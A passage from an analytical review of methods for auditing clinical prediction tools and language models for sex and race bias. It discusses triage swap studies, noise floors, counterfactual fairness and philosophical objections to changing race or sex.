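Young and Matthews made 9,346 such pairs from real visits to a Boston emergency department and gave them to five models, using four prompts (the instructions that accompany a case). Before running any model, they planned to treat a violation rate below 5% as random variation. All five models had rates above 5% with the standard prompt, which asked for a triage level and a brief justification.

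| Model | Violation rate | Female version less urgent | Male version less urgent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 0.92 |

The published results are the violation rates and the ratios. The two columns between them can be calculated from these results, and the ratio is the first of these columns divided by the second.

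Nemotron has by far the highest violation rate and DeepSeek's is about average, but DeepSeek's changes favor one sex more. DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent more than twice as often as the male version, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. Nemotron's changes were split almost equally, with the male version rated less urgent more often by 1.8 points.

This difference is also easier to compare across studies than the ratio. Young and Matthews consider their ratios, of up to 2.15, much larger than the effect in a French study by Guerra-Adames and colleagues, where a language model rated the same cases as less severe about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. If the French figure is in percentage points, the comparable differences in Young and Matthews's study are 1.7 points for Gemini and 4.4 for DeepSeek, which are not so far from it.

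DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where it rated the female version less urgent in 91 cases and the male version less urgent in only 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. Its ratio also rose with age, from 0.91 among patients under 45 to 2.13 among those aged 65 or over. In human care, by contrast, the gap in deaths between women and men after heart attacks is widest among younger patients. A calibration check would have missed DeepSeek's bias, because women and men whom it placed at the same triage level were admitted to hospital at nearly equal rates.

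EQUITRIAGE reports the effect of the gender swap within each racial group but did not swap race. DeepSeek's ratio ranged from 1.92 for Black patients to 2.79 for Hispanic patients, a difference that could be due to chance. If Hispanic patients made up 7.8% of the pairs, as they did of the department's visits, their ratio would come from about 106 changed results and have a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 4.3. That interval includes the ratio for white patients, 2.14.

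None of these figures is an estimate for a working emergency department. Young and Matthews balanced the sample across urgency levels and complaints, so 16.8% of the cases were at level 1, compared with 5.9% of the department's visits. The ESI's several cut-offs also tend to raise the rate. The written cases leave out much of what a triage nurse sees, such as whether the patient can walk or is struggling to breathe.

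### The test-retest floor

The test-retest floor is the share of results that change when the same unaltered patient is scored twice. Young and Matthews measured it directly for one model, Gemini-3-Flash. They ran 499 cases twice and two changed level, which gives a floor of 0.4% (95% interval 0.05% to 1.4%). Gemini's violation rate of 11.7% is far above that.

Their study also contains an indirect estimate of noise for all five models. One of the four prompts, the blind prompt, deletes the line with the patient's name, age and gender and replaces any "he" or "she" with "they". This makes the two versions of a pair identical, so any remaining change in triage level is noise. Young and Matthews present the blind results mainly as a test of whether hiding demographic details helps, but these results, shown in the last column of the next table, can also serve as a rough noise floor.

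| Model | Standard prompt | Step by step | Fairness instruction | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 46.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.6% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 57.5% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 46.9% | 34.3% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.9% | 48.9% | 63.5% |

With the standard prompt, Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano changed their answers clearly more often after a swap than on identical text. Mistral did not, and its changes split almost evenly between the sexes, so there is little evidence that it responds to gender, even though it failed the 5% limit. Nemotron changed its answer for 63.5% of identical pairs, compared with the 80% expected from random guessing among five levels. Most of its 43.8% violation rate is therefore probably noise, and a hospital would have reason to reject it for its inconsistency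 alone.

The estimate is rough because the blind text lacks the patient's age, which may make cases harder to judge and the answers less stable. If so, the true floor for the standard prompt is lower than estimated. Running the standard prompt twice on each model would measure it directly. The 5% limit can't replace that measurement, since it is more than ten times Gemini's measured floor and less than half of Mistral's estimated one.

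Aljohani and colleagues measured how often each model in their audit changed its answer when the case stayed the same, by scoring 352 children's cases five times each. Seven of the ten models gave identical answers in all five runs. Two runs disagreed in 0.5% of cases for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.9% for MedGemma-4B-IT and 72% for MedGemma-4B-PT, a version not trained to follow instructions. They left MedGemma-4B-PT out of the rest of the audit.

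### Separating the swap from the noise

Subtracting the floor from the violation rate seems the obvious correction, but it can go wrong. Imagine 100 female patients with borderline symptoms and a model that only decides whether a case is urgent. On any run, each patient has a 60% chance of an "urgent" answer as recorded and an 80% chance when the auditor changes her sex to male. The auditor scores both versions twice. On average, the results are:

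| Runs compared | Calculation | Patients whose results differ |
|---|---|---|
| Female version, twice | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 48 |
| Male version, twice | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 32 |
| Female version against male version | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 | 44 |

The 44% violation rate is below the 48% floor for the original records, so an auditor who repeated only those records would conclude that sex makes no difference. The rate should be compared with the average of the floors for the original and sex-changed records, which is 40%. It exceeds that average by 4 percentage points.

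Even this understates the effect. Let p be the chance of an "urgent" answer for the female version and q the chance for the male version. If the runs are independent, the violation rate minus the average floor is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

The excess is the square of the shift, so a shift of 20 points adds only 4 points to the rate. (With five levels, the excess is half the sum of the squared shifts in the chance of each level.) Counting the disagreements in each direction separately gives the shift itself. Only the male version is rated urgent for 32 of the 100 patients, and only the female version for 12. The difference of 20 points equals the gap between 60% and 80%. Noise cancels out of this difference because it is equally likely to favour either version.

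The formula shows how DeepSeek can be biased even though its violation rate was nearly the same with gender swapped (12.0%) as on identical text (11.9%). In a yes-or-no version of the task, a shift of 4.4 points in every case would raise the violation rate by only about 0.2 points. The evidence of bias is that changes in one direction outnumbered changes in the other two to one, which noise could not plausibly produce in more than a thousand changed pairs. The excess over the identical-text rate is still useful for detecting shifts that cancel out in the signed count.

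With more runs, an auditor can estimate p and q for each case. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of Chinese language models that varied sex and ethnicity among other things, ran every prompt 25 times. For a single case with a true chance of 60%, 25 runs give a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, but averaging over many cases reduces the error.

### Numerical settings

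A model can give the same answers every time on one computer system but different answers on another. *Same Model, Different People* kept the model, records and threshold fixed and varied how computers carried out the calculations. A language model with 4 billion parameters flagged hospital stays likely to be followed by readmission within 30 days. Switching from 64-bit arithmetic to an 8-bit format that companies commonly use to save computing power changed 822 of its 19,938 decisions, or 4.1%. Both runs of the 8-bit version changed the same decisions, so repeating the test on either system alone would not have revealed the problem.

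Many of these changes occurred because the 8-bit version flagged more or fewer patients overall. When each version flagged its own top 10%, 232 stays dropped off the list and 232 others replaced them, about one in nine of those flagged. If a hospital used such a list to offer extra support after discharge, some of the patients receiving it would be different. However, the model was barely better than chance at predicting readmission, so the counts measure how much its decisions changed, not harm to patients. Besides changing the arithmetic, the 8-bit format rounds the model's weights and involves different software. A setting that changed only the arithmetic altered 7 decisions, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic altered none. Simple point scores such as CHA2DS2-VASc don't change in these formats because computers add small whole numbers exactly.

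*Same Model, Different People* also tested Mistral Small 3.2, one of the five models in EQUITRIAGE. On the researchers' own machines, two runs with the same settings gave the same decisions. In EQUITRIAGE, which used the model through an online service, identical texts got different levels 13.5% of the time. The comparison is loose because the studies used different tasks and only EQUITRIAGE had the model write out a justification, but it suggests that much of the noise comes from how a model is run, and that a noise floor measured on one system may not hold on another.

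### Name and gender

The main swap in EQUITRIAGE changed both the name and the stated gender, so Young and Matthews tested these changes separately on two models. One test changed only the stated gender, producing "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another changed only the name, replacing it with one associated with the same gender and race, such as Aaliyah for Keisha.

| Change | DeepSeek: rate | DeepSeek: ratio | Gemini: rate | Gemini: ratio |
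|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

Changing only the word for the patient's gender biases DeepSeek's results against women. Replacing the name Keisha with Aaliyah, which changes nothing medically or demographically relevant, altered 9.9% of results in no consistent direction. This is another sign that most of the changes in DeepSeek's results are noise.

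Oddly, changing one detail altered more of the Gemini results than changing both. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answers are more stable when the name fits the stated gender. But they also ran the partial swaps through a different online service from the main test, which could explain the difference. They report exactly three new results per pair, one for each partial test, so they apparently didn't score the original records again on the new service. If so, every comparison includes the effect of changing services as well as the effect of the swap. The two services may agree closely, but nobody has checked. The DeepSeek tests all used one service, so they are easier to trust.

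Neither test gave a woman a man's name without also changing her stated gender, so it is unclear how much a gendered name adds. DeepSeek's ratio was higher when both name and gender changed than when only gender did, so names probably have some effect.

### Prompts that hide or discourage the use of demographics

Hiding the name, age and gender cut Gemini's violation rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, within the range of its test-retest floor. A stable model's rate has to fall this way because nothing is left to swap, just as when race is removed from a risk equation. Gemini's agreement with the nurse's level fell only slightly, from 44.3% to 43.4% of cases. Nemotron's fell from 35.2% to 26.7%, although some of that drop may come from hiding age, which is medically relevant.

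Young and Matthews cite *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* for evidence that details such as medication names can act as proxies for demographic information removed from a case. An attribute swap cannot detect these proxies.

In a further test, Young and Matthews hid the name and gender but kept the age. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, compared with 1.00 when they hid the age as well, and they conclude that age accounts for part of the bias. This doesn't follow, because two copies of a case with the same age and no gender are identical, so age cannot favour one over the other. The ratio of 1.25 comes from comparing each partly blinded case with its original, which still stated the gender.

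The fairness instruction told models to use only clinical severity and to ignore age, gender, race and name. With it, Gemini's rate stayed at 11.7%, but its ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, which is no longer clearly different from 1. GPT-4.1-Nano's rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and the model now rated the male version as the less urgent one more often than the female version, by about 4 percentage points. Young and Matthews think the instruction may draw a model's attention to the details it is supposed to ignore. Some of the increase could also be noise, because they did not repeat any case with this prompt.

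Asking the models to reason step by step raised the violation rate in four of the five. DeepSeek's rose from 12.0% to 57.5%, and the difference between the two directions nearly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points. The ratio between them fell from 2.15 to 1.35, but only because many more results changed in both directions. All five models also agreed less with the nurses.

Gemini's rate stayed at 11.6%, but only because it put 93% of the cases at level 1, which left few answers to change. With the standard prompt, it had put only 1.6% there. Young and Matthews attribute the shift to reasoning that treats every risk factor as a reason for more urgency. Another possible explanation is that their software misread some of the longer replies, which they cut off at 1,024 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one).

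### Audits that change race

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, wrote each emergency case in 12 versions, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. They report the average urgency level for each version, where lower numbers are more urgent, instead of a violation rate. The largest gap was in GPT-4o-mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05. No model rated white men as the most urgent group. Claude 3 Sonnet also rated women as more urgent on average (2.68 against 2.95 for men), the opposite of DeepSeek's bias in EQUITRIAGE.

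GPT-4o-mini's average difference of 0.66 levels between those two versions implies a violation rate of at least about 17%, because the scale allows a case to change by at most four levels. If every change were by one level, the rate would be at least 66%. The samples were small, and the published averages are consistent with 65 cases for GPT-4o-mini and 42 for Claude 3 Sonnet, but the differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

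In this study, step-by-step prompting reduced the differences between groups. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's most and least urgent groups shrank from 0.66 to 0.23 triage levels. The violation rate can rise even as this gap shrinks, because random changes cancel out in an average but still add to a count of changes. Random changes do not explain why DeepSeek's bias against women grew in absolute terms under such a prompt. The studies tested different models, and the effect of step-by-step reasoning may depend on the model.

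Aljohani and colleagues took children's cases that mentioned no race or language and added one line, such as the patient's race or the need for an interpreter. They did not test sex. They prompted the models to ignore such information, but the share of results that changed still ranged from 4.6%, for a small model they had trained further on triage cases, to 71.7%, for MedGemma-27B-Text-IT. MedGemma had given identical answers in all five repeat runs, so random noise can't explain its changes.

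This compares a case with a stated race to one without, so it isn't a violation rate for race. Part of the effect may come from adding a line, whatever its content. Stating that the patient spoke English changed 19% of results for the original Qwen2.5-7B, before its further training.

In the further-trained model, adding "White" changed 4.8% of results and adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 4.3%. A true swap from white to Black would therefore change at least 0.6% of results, the difference between the two figures, and at most 9.1%, their sum. The upper limit holds because the two versions of a case can differ only if at least one of them differs from the original.

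Aljohani and colleagues also checked that this model's low rate did not come from giving the same answer whatever the input, by adding clinical facts that should raise the urgency. Stating that the child was having a seizure moved every case to a more urgent level, and stating that the child had severe breathing difficulty moved 93%. EQUITRIAGE did not include such a check, which would have revealed Gemini's near-constant answers to the step-by-step prompt.

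Low violation rates can also be misleading in *mFARM*, which tested four small open models on whether a patient needed immediate emergency care. The correct answer was "yes" in half of the 1,020 test cases. Before further training, three of the models were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and the models often gave nearly everyone the same answer. A model that always answers "yes" has a violation rate of zero because changing the patient's sex or race never changes its answer. Further training raised the accuracy of all four models to about 74%.

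*mFARM* measures fairness from the predicted probability of a "yes" instead of the answer itself, so it can detect shifts too small to change a decision. It compares 12 combinations of race and gender with each other and with a version that states neither, and combines five measures into a score from 0 to 1 (best). When the researchers cut the case down to the complaint and the patient's age, Qwen's score fell from 0.69 to 0. One plausible reason is that demographic details affect a model's answer more when the case includes little other information. Lower numerical precision had no consistent effect on the score.

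Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran the largest of these audits, reported in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected 1.7 million answers about triage, tests, treatment and mental health. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care more often than the reference group. They recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. These results compare groups of answers, so they don't give the share of patients whose triage level would change if only the label changed.

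| Audit | Models | Change to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Matthews | GPT-4.1-Nano, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2, Nemotron-3-Super | Gender and name swapped |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.1-70B | Sex and race swapped together |
| Aljohani and colleagues | Three Qwen2.5 models, four MedGemma models, MedLLaMA2-7B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B | Race, language or another detail added |
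| *mFARM* | Mistral-7B, BioMistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, BioLlama3-8B | Race and gender added together |
| Omar and colleagues | Nine proprietary and open models | Social and demographic labels varied |

None of these audits includes the leading models of late 2026, and newer models do not necessarily vary less. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 labels in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025). Its decisions varied with the labels at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o, and it seemed to do worse on several measures.

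## Whether changing one field describes a possible patient

Sex affects body size, many laboratory values and the diagnoses a person can have, so a man's record relabelled "female" may not describe a possible patient. Some critics would therefore also change the other values in the record that sex or race has affected. Others doubt that anyone can change sex or race alone, even hypothetically.

### Records that describe nobody

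Some swapped records are close to impossible, such as a woman with an enlarged prostate. Many more are only unlikely, and an auditor who checks one value at a time can miss them. Suppose men average one standard deviation more than women on each of nine unrelated measurements. On any single measurement, about 16% of women reach the male average. But a man who is average for men on all nine is √9 = 3 standard deviations from the average woman, and only about 0.1% of women are that far out in the same direction.

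The study of COMPAS models used a similar method, shuffling one column between people. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) warns that this can create "impossible data", such as retired children or people who finished high school before they were born, which forces the model to extrapolate.

Training data barely constrain what a model does with such records. Two decision trees that predict the same disease could both give women a risk of 6%, men without an enlarged prostate 8%, and men with one 12%. The first tree splits on sex and then, for men only, on whether the patient has an enlarged prostate. The second splits on enlarged prostate first, and then on sex only for patients without one.

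| Patients | Risk as recorded | Sex swapped, first tree | Sex swapped, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Men without an enlarged prostate | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Men with an enlarged prostate | 12% | 6% | 12% |

At a 10% threshold, swapping sex changes the first tree's result for every man with an enlarged prostate but never changes the second tree's result. If these men make up a tenth of the patients, the violation rate is 10% for the first tree and zero for the second. The trees agree on every real patient, so no one could tell them apart using ordinary patient data, however much they had.

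*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two correlated inputs. A random forest's predictions also changed with the other input when the two took values that seldom occur together. Swapping sex could produce violations in the same way, even if sex added nothing to the predictions for real patients. Logistic models without interactions are less exposed to this problem because a swap changes the log-odds by the same weight b for every record, however unlikely the record is.

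The usual remedy is to leave out sex-linked conditions, as Young and Matthews did. This removes the near-impossible records but keeps the unlikely ones, and it can miss a sex-linked condition that appears only indirectly, such as through a prostate drug in the medication list.

For a more informative, graded check, the auditor could train a second model to estimate, from the other fields, the probability that each patient is a woman. If that probability is 1% for a man's record, only about one in a hundred real patients with similar values is a woman, and the swapped copy is suspect. If violations are as common among patients with probabilities between 30% and 70% as among the rest, extrapolation to unusual combinations of values is unlikely to explain them.

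Real records also sometimes contain unusual combinations, because clerks make mistakes and because transgender patients may have a recorded sex that doesn't match their organs or hormone levels. A hospital has good reason to know how its software handles these records, though it can't learn much about typical patients from the results.

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) avoids unlikely records by giving each woman a counterpart who is typical of men. Like the tests that match real patients, it pairs similar records, but it maps the whole group of women onto the whole group of men, keeping the total distance between partners as small as possible. A neural network generates the counterparts. The auditor then lists the women whose result differs from their counterpart's.

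Black and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that uses hair length and work experience but not gender, so there is no gender field to swap. The rejected women whose male counterparts got the job had much less work experience than those men. Whether that is discrimination depends on whether the job requires the experience, and they treat a list of such women as a starting point for investigation.

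### Changing what sex has caused as well

Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction stay the same had the person's protected attribute been different, including everything that attribute causes. The definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. It needs a causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each observed variable depends on others and on unobserved background factors U. Let A be the protected attribute, with recorded value a and alternative value a′, let X be the other inputs, and let Ŷ be the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible prediction y,

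P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides of the comparison describe the same person, with the same background factors U. The auditor infers U from the person's record, changes A (sex or race) in the equations, and recomputes every variable that depends on A before running the predictor again. An attribute swap omits the recomputation, so those variables keep their original values.

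Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level usually means that they are working poorly. Women have less muscle on average, so suppose their creatinine is 0.2 units lower than that of men with equal kidney function. Suppose also that two risk models each add 1.0 to the log-odds per unit of creatinine, but one also adds 0.2 for women while the other ignores sex. A woman with a creatinine of 0.9 would then have the same kidney function as a man with 1.1.

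| Version of the patient | Log-odds added, model with sex term | Log-odds added, model without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Woman as recorded, creatinine 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Attribute swap: man, creatinine 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Causal test: man, creatinine 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The model without sex passes the swap test but fails the causal test, because it gives the woman a lower risk than a man whose kidneys work equally well. The model with the sex term has the opposite results.

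More generally, let w be the weight on creatinine, δ the amount by which women's level is lower, and b the points added for women. The swap measures b, and the causal test measures b − wδ. A model can pass both only if b and wδ are both zero, so it must have no sex term and use no input that sex affects, unless the effects through several inputs cancel out.

The size of the disagreement is easy to calculate. Suppose that, at equal kidney function, the log-odds have the same distribution in both sexes as in the first clinic above, with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. With equal numbers of women and men and a 10% threshold, the model with the sex term has a violation rate of 5.3% under the swap and zero under the causal test. The model without sex has zero under the swap and 5.0% under the causal test. An auditor who chose between them by violation rate would pick the one that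 underestimates women's risk. (The score that ranks patients for liver transplants has a sex term partly for this reason.)

Kusner and colleagues describe the same pattern in car insurance. Aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than other drivers. A price based only on whether the car is red therefore overcharges that group. In a linear model, adding race removes the overcharge.

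They also tested the idea on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades. A model that didn't use race or sex would have a swap violation rate of zero, but its predictions still shifted when they simulated students of another race. Changing sex had little effect because sex was only weakly linked to the test scores. Their two counterfactually fair models had typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929. The model without race or sex was more accurate, at 0.894, and the model with both was the most accurate, at 0.873.

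Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, illustrate the choice of comparison with a tenure case. A university turns down Clara, a mother with 12 publications, and Mike, who also has 12, but promotes Vincent, who has 18. Clara has no complaint if Mike is the right comparison. But if she would have had about six more publications without the demands of motherhood, Vincent may be the better comparison, and she would have a complaint. They don't claim that either comparison is always right, but argue that testers should choose one openly instead of comparing her with Mike by default.

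Counterfactual fairness, the causal test, has a serious weakness in medicine because it does not distinguish between a misleading measurement and a real difference in health. Suppose women's creatinine is lower because their kidneys really are healthier. The numbers in the table stay the same, so the model with the sex term still passes, even though it now overestimates women's risk. The model without sex is now accurate, but it fails. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence because they want decisions to rest only on what the protected attribute has not caused. A heart-disease score that correctly predicts more disease in men could not meet that standard.

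The equations are also hard to check. Kusner and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not settle which set is right. An attribute swap doesn't require assuming any equations, which is its main practical advantage.

### Simulated counterparts for hospital patients

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) adapts the definition to medicine by requiring equal predictions for a patient and a simulated counterpart only when both have the same outcome. If changing a patient's sex would also have changed whether the patient died, the two predictions may differ, so the model can still reflect real differences in risk.

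The study used the records of 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospital from 2010 onwards. At the end of the day of admission, the models predicted whether a patient would stay at least seven days (20.1% did) and whether they would die in hospital (2.3% did). The models used up to 368,117 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the record contained a particular diagnosis, prescription or laboratory order. The inputs did not include test results, so a correction like the one for creatinine was impossible.

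In the causal graph, unobserved factors U and the protected attribute A both affect the record X and the outcome Y, and X and Y are independent given U and A. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learned to infer U from each patient's record. It then generated a new record and outcome for the same U but a different race, sex or age group.

The training of the prediction model had three parts. The model had to predict well for real patients, predict well for simulated ones, and keep a patient's log-odds ℓ close to the counterpart's log-odds ℓ′. The third part is the penalty

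λ × 1{y = y′} × (ℓ′ − ℓ)²,

where y and y′ are the two outcomes and λ sets the strength. The table gives the AUROC when race or ethnicity was the protected attribute.

| Model | Long stay | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| Simulated counterparts, λ = 0 | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.820 |
| λ = 1 | 0.845 | 0.800 |
| λ = 10 | 0.843 | 0.800 |

Predictive performance fell only slightly for long stays, and the fall did not grow with the penalty. It fell much more for deaths. More than a third of that fall had already occurred with no penalty (λ = 0), probably because training on simulated patients itself reduced performance. Deaths were rare, so the autoencoder had few records of dying patients to learn from.

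Without the penalty, changing patients' race from Black to any other group lowered their average predicted chance of a long stay, even when the simulated outcome stayed the same. Changing other patients' race to Black raised it. The penalty greatly reduced these average differences, which are not violation rates.

The main limitation, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, is that the autoencoder can reproduce the observed data and still be wrong about what would have happened if a patient had been of another race. A model that treats patients and their simulated counterparts equally may therefore still be unfair.

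Later methods make it easier to equalise predictions but don't solve this problem. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method by Zuo and colleagues that combines a person's actual and counterfactual records, for example by averaging them, before making a prediction. Another method averages the two predictions, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each group. Averaging removes the difference between actual and counterfactual predictions by design, but only if the counterfactual records are right. *FairPFN* (2025) measures the absolute difference between these predictions for each person. The share of differences larger than ε would be a causal version of the tolerance rate.

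One way to make fewer assumptions is to calculate a range of possible effects instead of one figure, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does. For the effect of sex on COMPAS reoffending scores, the range was too wide to support a conclusion.

*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) divides the gap between groups into a direct effect of the attribute, an indirect effect through things it influences, and a remainder from common causes. In one analysis it describes, the indirect effect raised minority patients' risk of death through worse chronic health, more severe illness and more urgent admissions. Changing only the attribute would leave all three unchanged.

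*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) may offer the most practical approach. If doctors test one group less often, its members get diagnosed later, and a model trained on diagnoses will underestimate their risk. The paper's model instead estimates the patient's chance of being diagnosed if the health system had made testing decisions as though the patient belonged to the reference group. The paper acknowledges that this intervention is not necessarily well defined, but a hypothetical change to the health system's behaviour is easier to make sense of than a change to the patient's race.

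### The objection that sex and race are not separable traits

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that modularity fails for social categories such as sex. Modularity is the assumption in causal models that one cause-and-effect link can be changed while the others stay the same. They also reject the idea that sex is a trait that a person simply has and that then causes other things.

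Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments; it arose because women applied more often to competitive ones. A causal analyst would draw one arrow from sex to department choice and another from sex to admission, and hold the department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, so an analyst cannot remove it and still be studying sex.

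They argue that if all such associations disappeared, sex would resemble having attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational or unkind, but it would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because that wrong depends on how society treats the group in many other settings.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing theories of race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, it is doubtful that anyone can change one person's race and keep everything else the same. They consider the remaining theory, that race is a set of biological features, scientifically outdated and potentially harmful.

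They also argue that "the same patient, but white" is vague. Many imaginary patients fit that description, so two auditors who keep different things fixed can reach opposite conclusions. They therefore list questions for developers to answer first, including what the developers think race is, whom they consulted, and why it makes sense to keep nearly everything else about a person fixed.

Kusner and colleagues, who defend causal tests, consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. They point to experiments that randomise the names on job applications, which in their view change one aspect of race, such as how employers perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people disagree about what the perception of race is, so the researcher still has to choose a theory.

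In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that race consists of other social and physical features, but argue that it can still be a cause. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson object because the object is red, even though anything red must be some particular shade. Similarly, race can cause worse treatment even though changing it always means changing some of the features that make it up. The researcher has to state which features those are, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them is partly a moral judgement.

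Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that race has a range of effects. At one extreme, only race changes, as in an attribute swap. At the other, the neighbourhood, record and other characteristics typical of each race change with it. Membership of a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, so a file that combines one race with a profile typical of another is "atypical, not ill-defined".

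Whether other traits are held fixed can decide a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. The effect of a candidate's ethnicity was indistinguishable from zero when all other traits were equal, but voters preferred Hispanic candidates when those traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society.

### A test of a recorded field

A more modest reply works better for clinical scores. An auditor doesn't need a theory of race to change "Black" to "white" in the pooled cohort equations, because the auditor can enter either code and the software selects the matching weights. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede something close to this when they draw a parallel with religion. They say one could easily describe a Catholic who rejects the pope's infallibility and see how a decision-maker responds. They deny only that the response would isolate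 the effect of Catholicism.

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) explains the logic of experiments with job applicants. If two candidates differ only in race or gender and employers treat them differently, the decision must take race or gender into account. The paper adds that such tests often don't transfer to algorithms, because many algorithms have no race or gender input.

This reply defends the swap by narrowing what it is meant to show. A violation rate above zero proves that the software uses the field for some records, but it doesn't measure discrimination in the broader sense that concerns Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. Their objection still applies to inferring from a rate of zero that a score treats women and men, or Black and white patients, fairly.

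The reply is also weaker for language models, which take text as input instead of codes. Leavitt points out that a cue that changes the race a person perceives may also change other perceptions. If language models respond similarly, replacing Keisha with DeShawn could change the output through associations with income or lifestyle as well as gender. The swap would still show that the output depends on the wording, but the cause would be less clear.

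### Whether sex and race are relevant differences

Even a clear swap counts as a violation only if sex or race should make no difference. Setting the distance between the two records to zero relies on that judgement. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) examined this choice for American tools that predict reoffending, in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*.

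In one study, 234 people saw 14 pairs of real defendants. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal histories, but a model had rated one low-risk and the other high-risk. Each participant judged whether the different ratings were fair. One group saw only the criminal histories, and three other groups also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. If, for example, seeing race made people more willing to call the ratings fair, that would suggest that using race makes a measure of similarity worse.

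| Information shown | Ratings judged fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Also race | 55.9% |
| Also sex | 54.2% |
| Also age | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless concluded, on legal and policy grounds, that measures of similarity should include age and sex but ignore race. American courts scrutinise classifications by race most strictly, followed by sex and then age. Men and younger people also commit more violence on average, while research suggests that community disadvantage explains some racial differences in violence.

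The experiment gives no reason to treat sex and race differently. The paper counts the lack of a significant effect for sex as a point in favour of including it, but the result for race was not significant either. Only 17.5% of participants thought a model should use sex as an input, and 6.0% thought it should use race.

The same division might suit some clinical scores, but it would need a medical justification. Gao and colleagues warn that forcing a model to give positive results equally often in each group can stop it from learning a real link between a protected attribute and a disease. How much a score may depend on sex will therefore differ between diseases. An auditor could set the distance for race to zero and allow for sex only the difference that good evidence supports. For example, if being male multiplied the odds of a disease by 1.35, a sex weight of up to 0.3 in the log-odds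 would be acceptable.

### Manipulation through the choice of similarity

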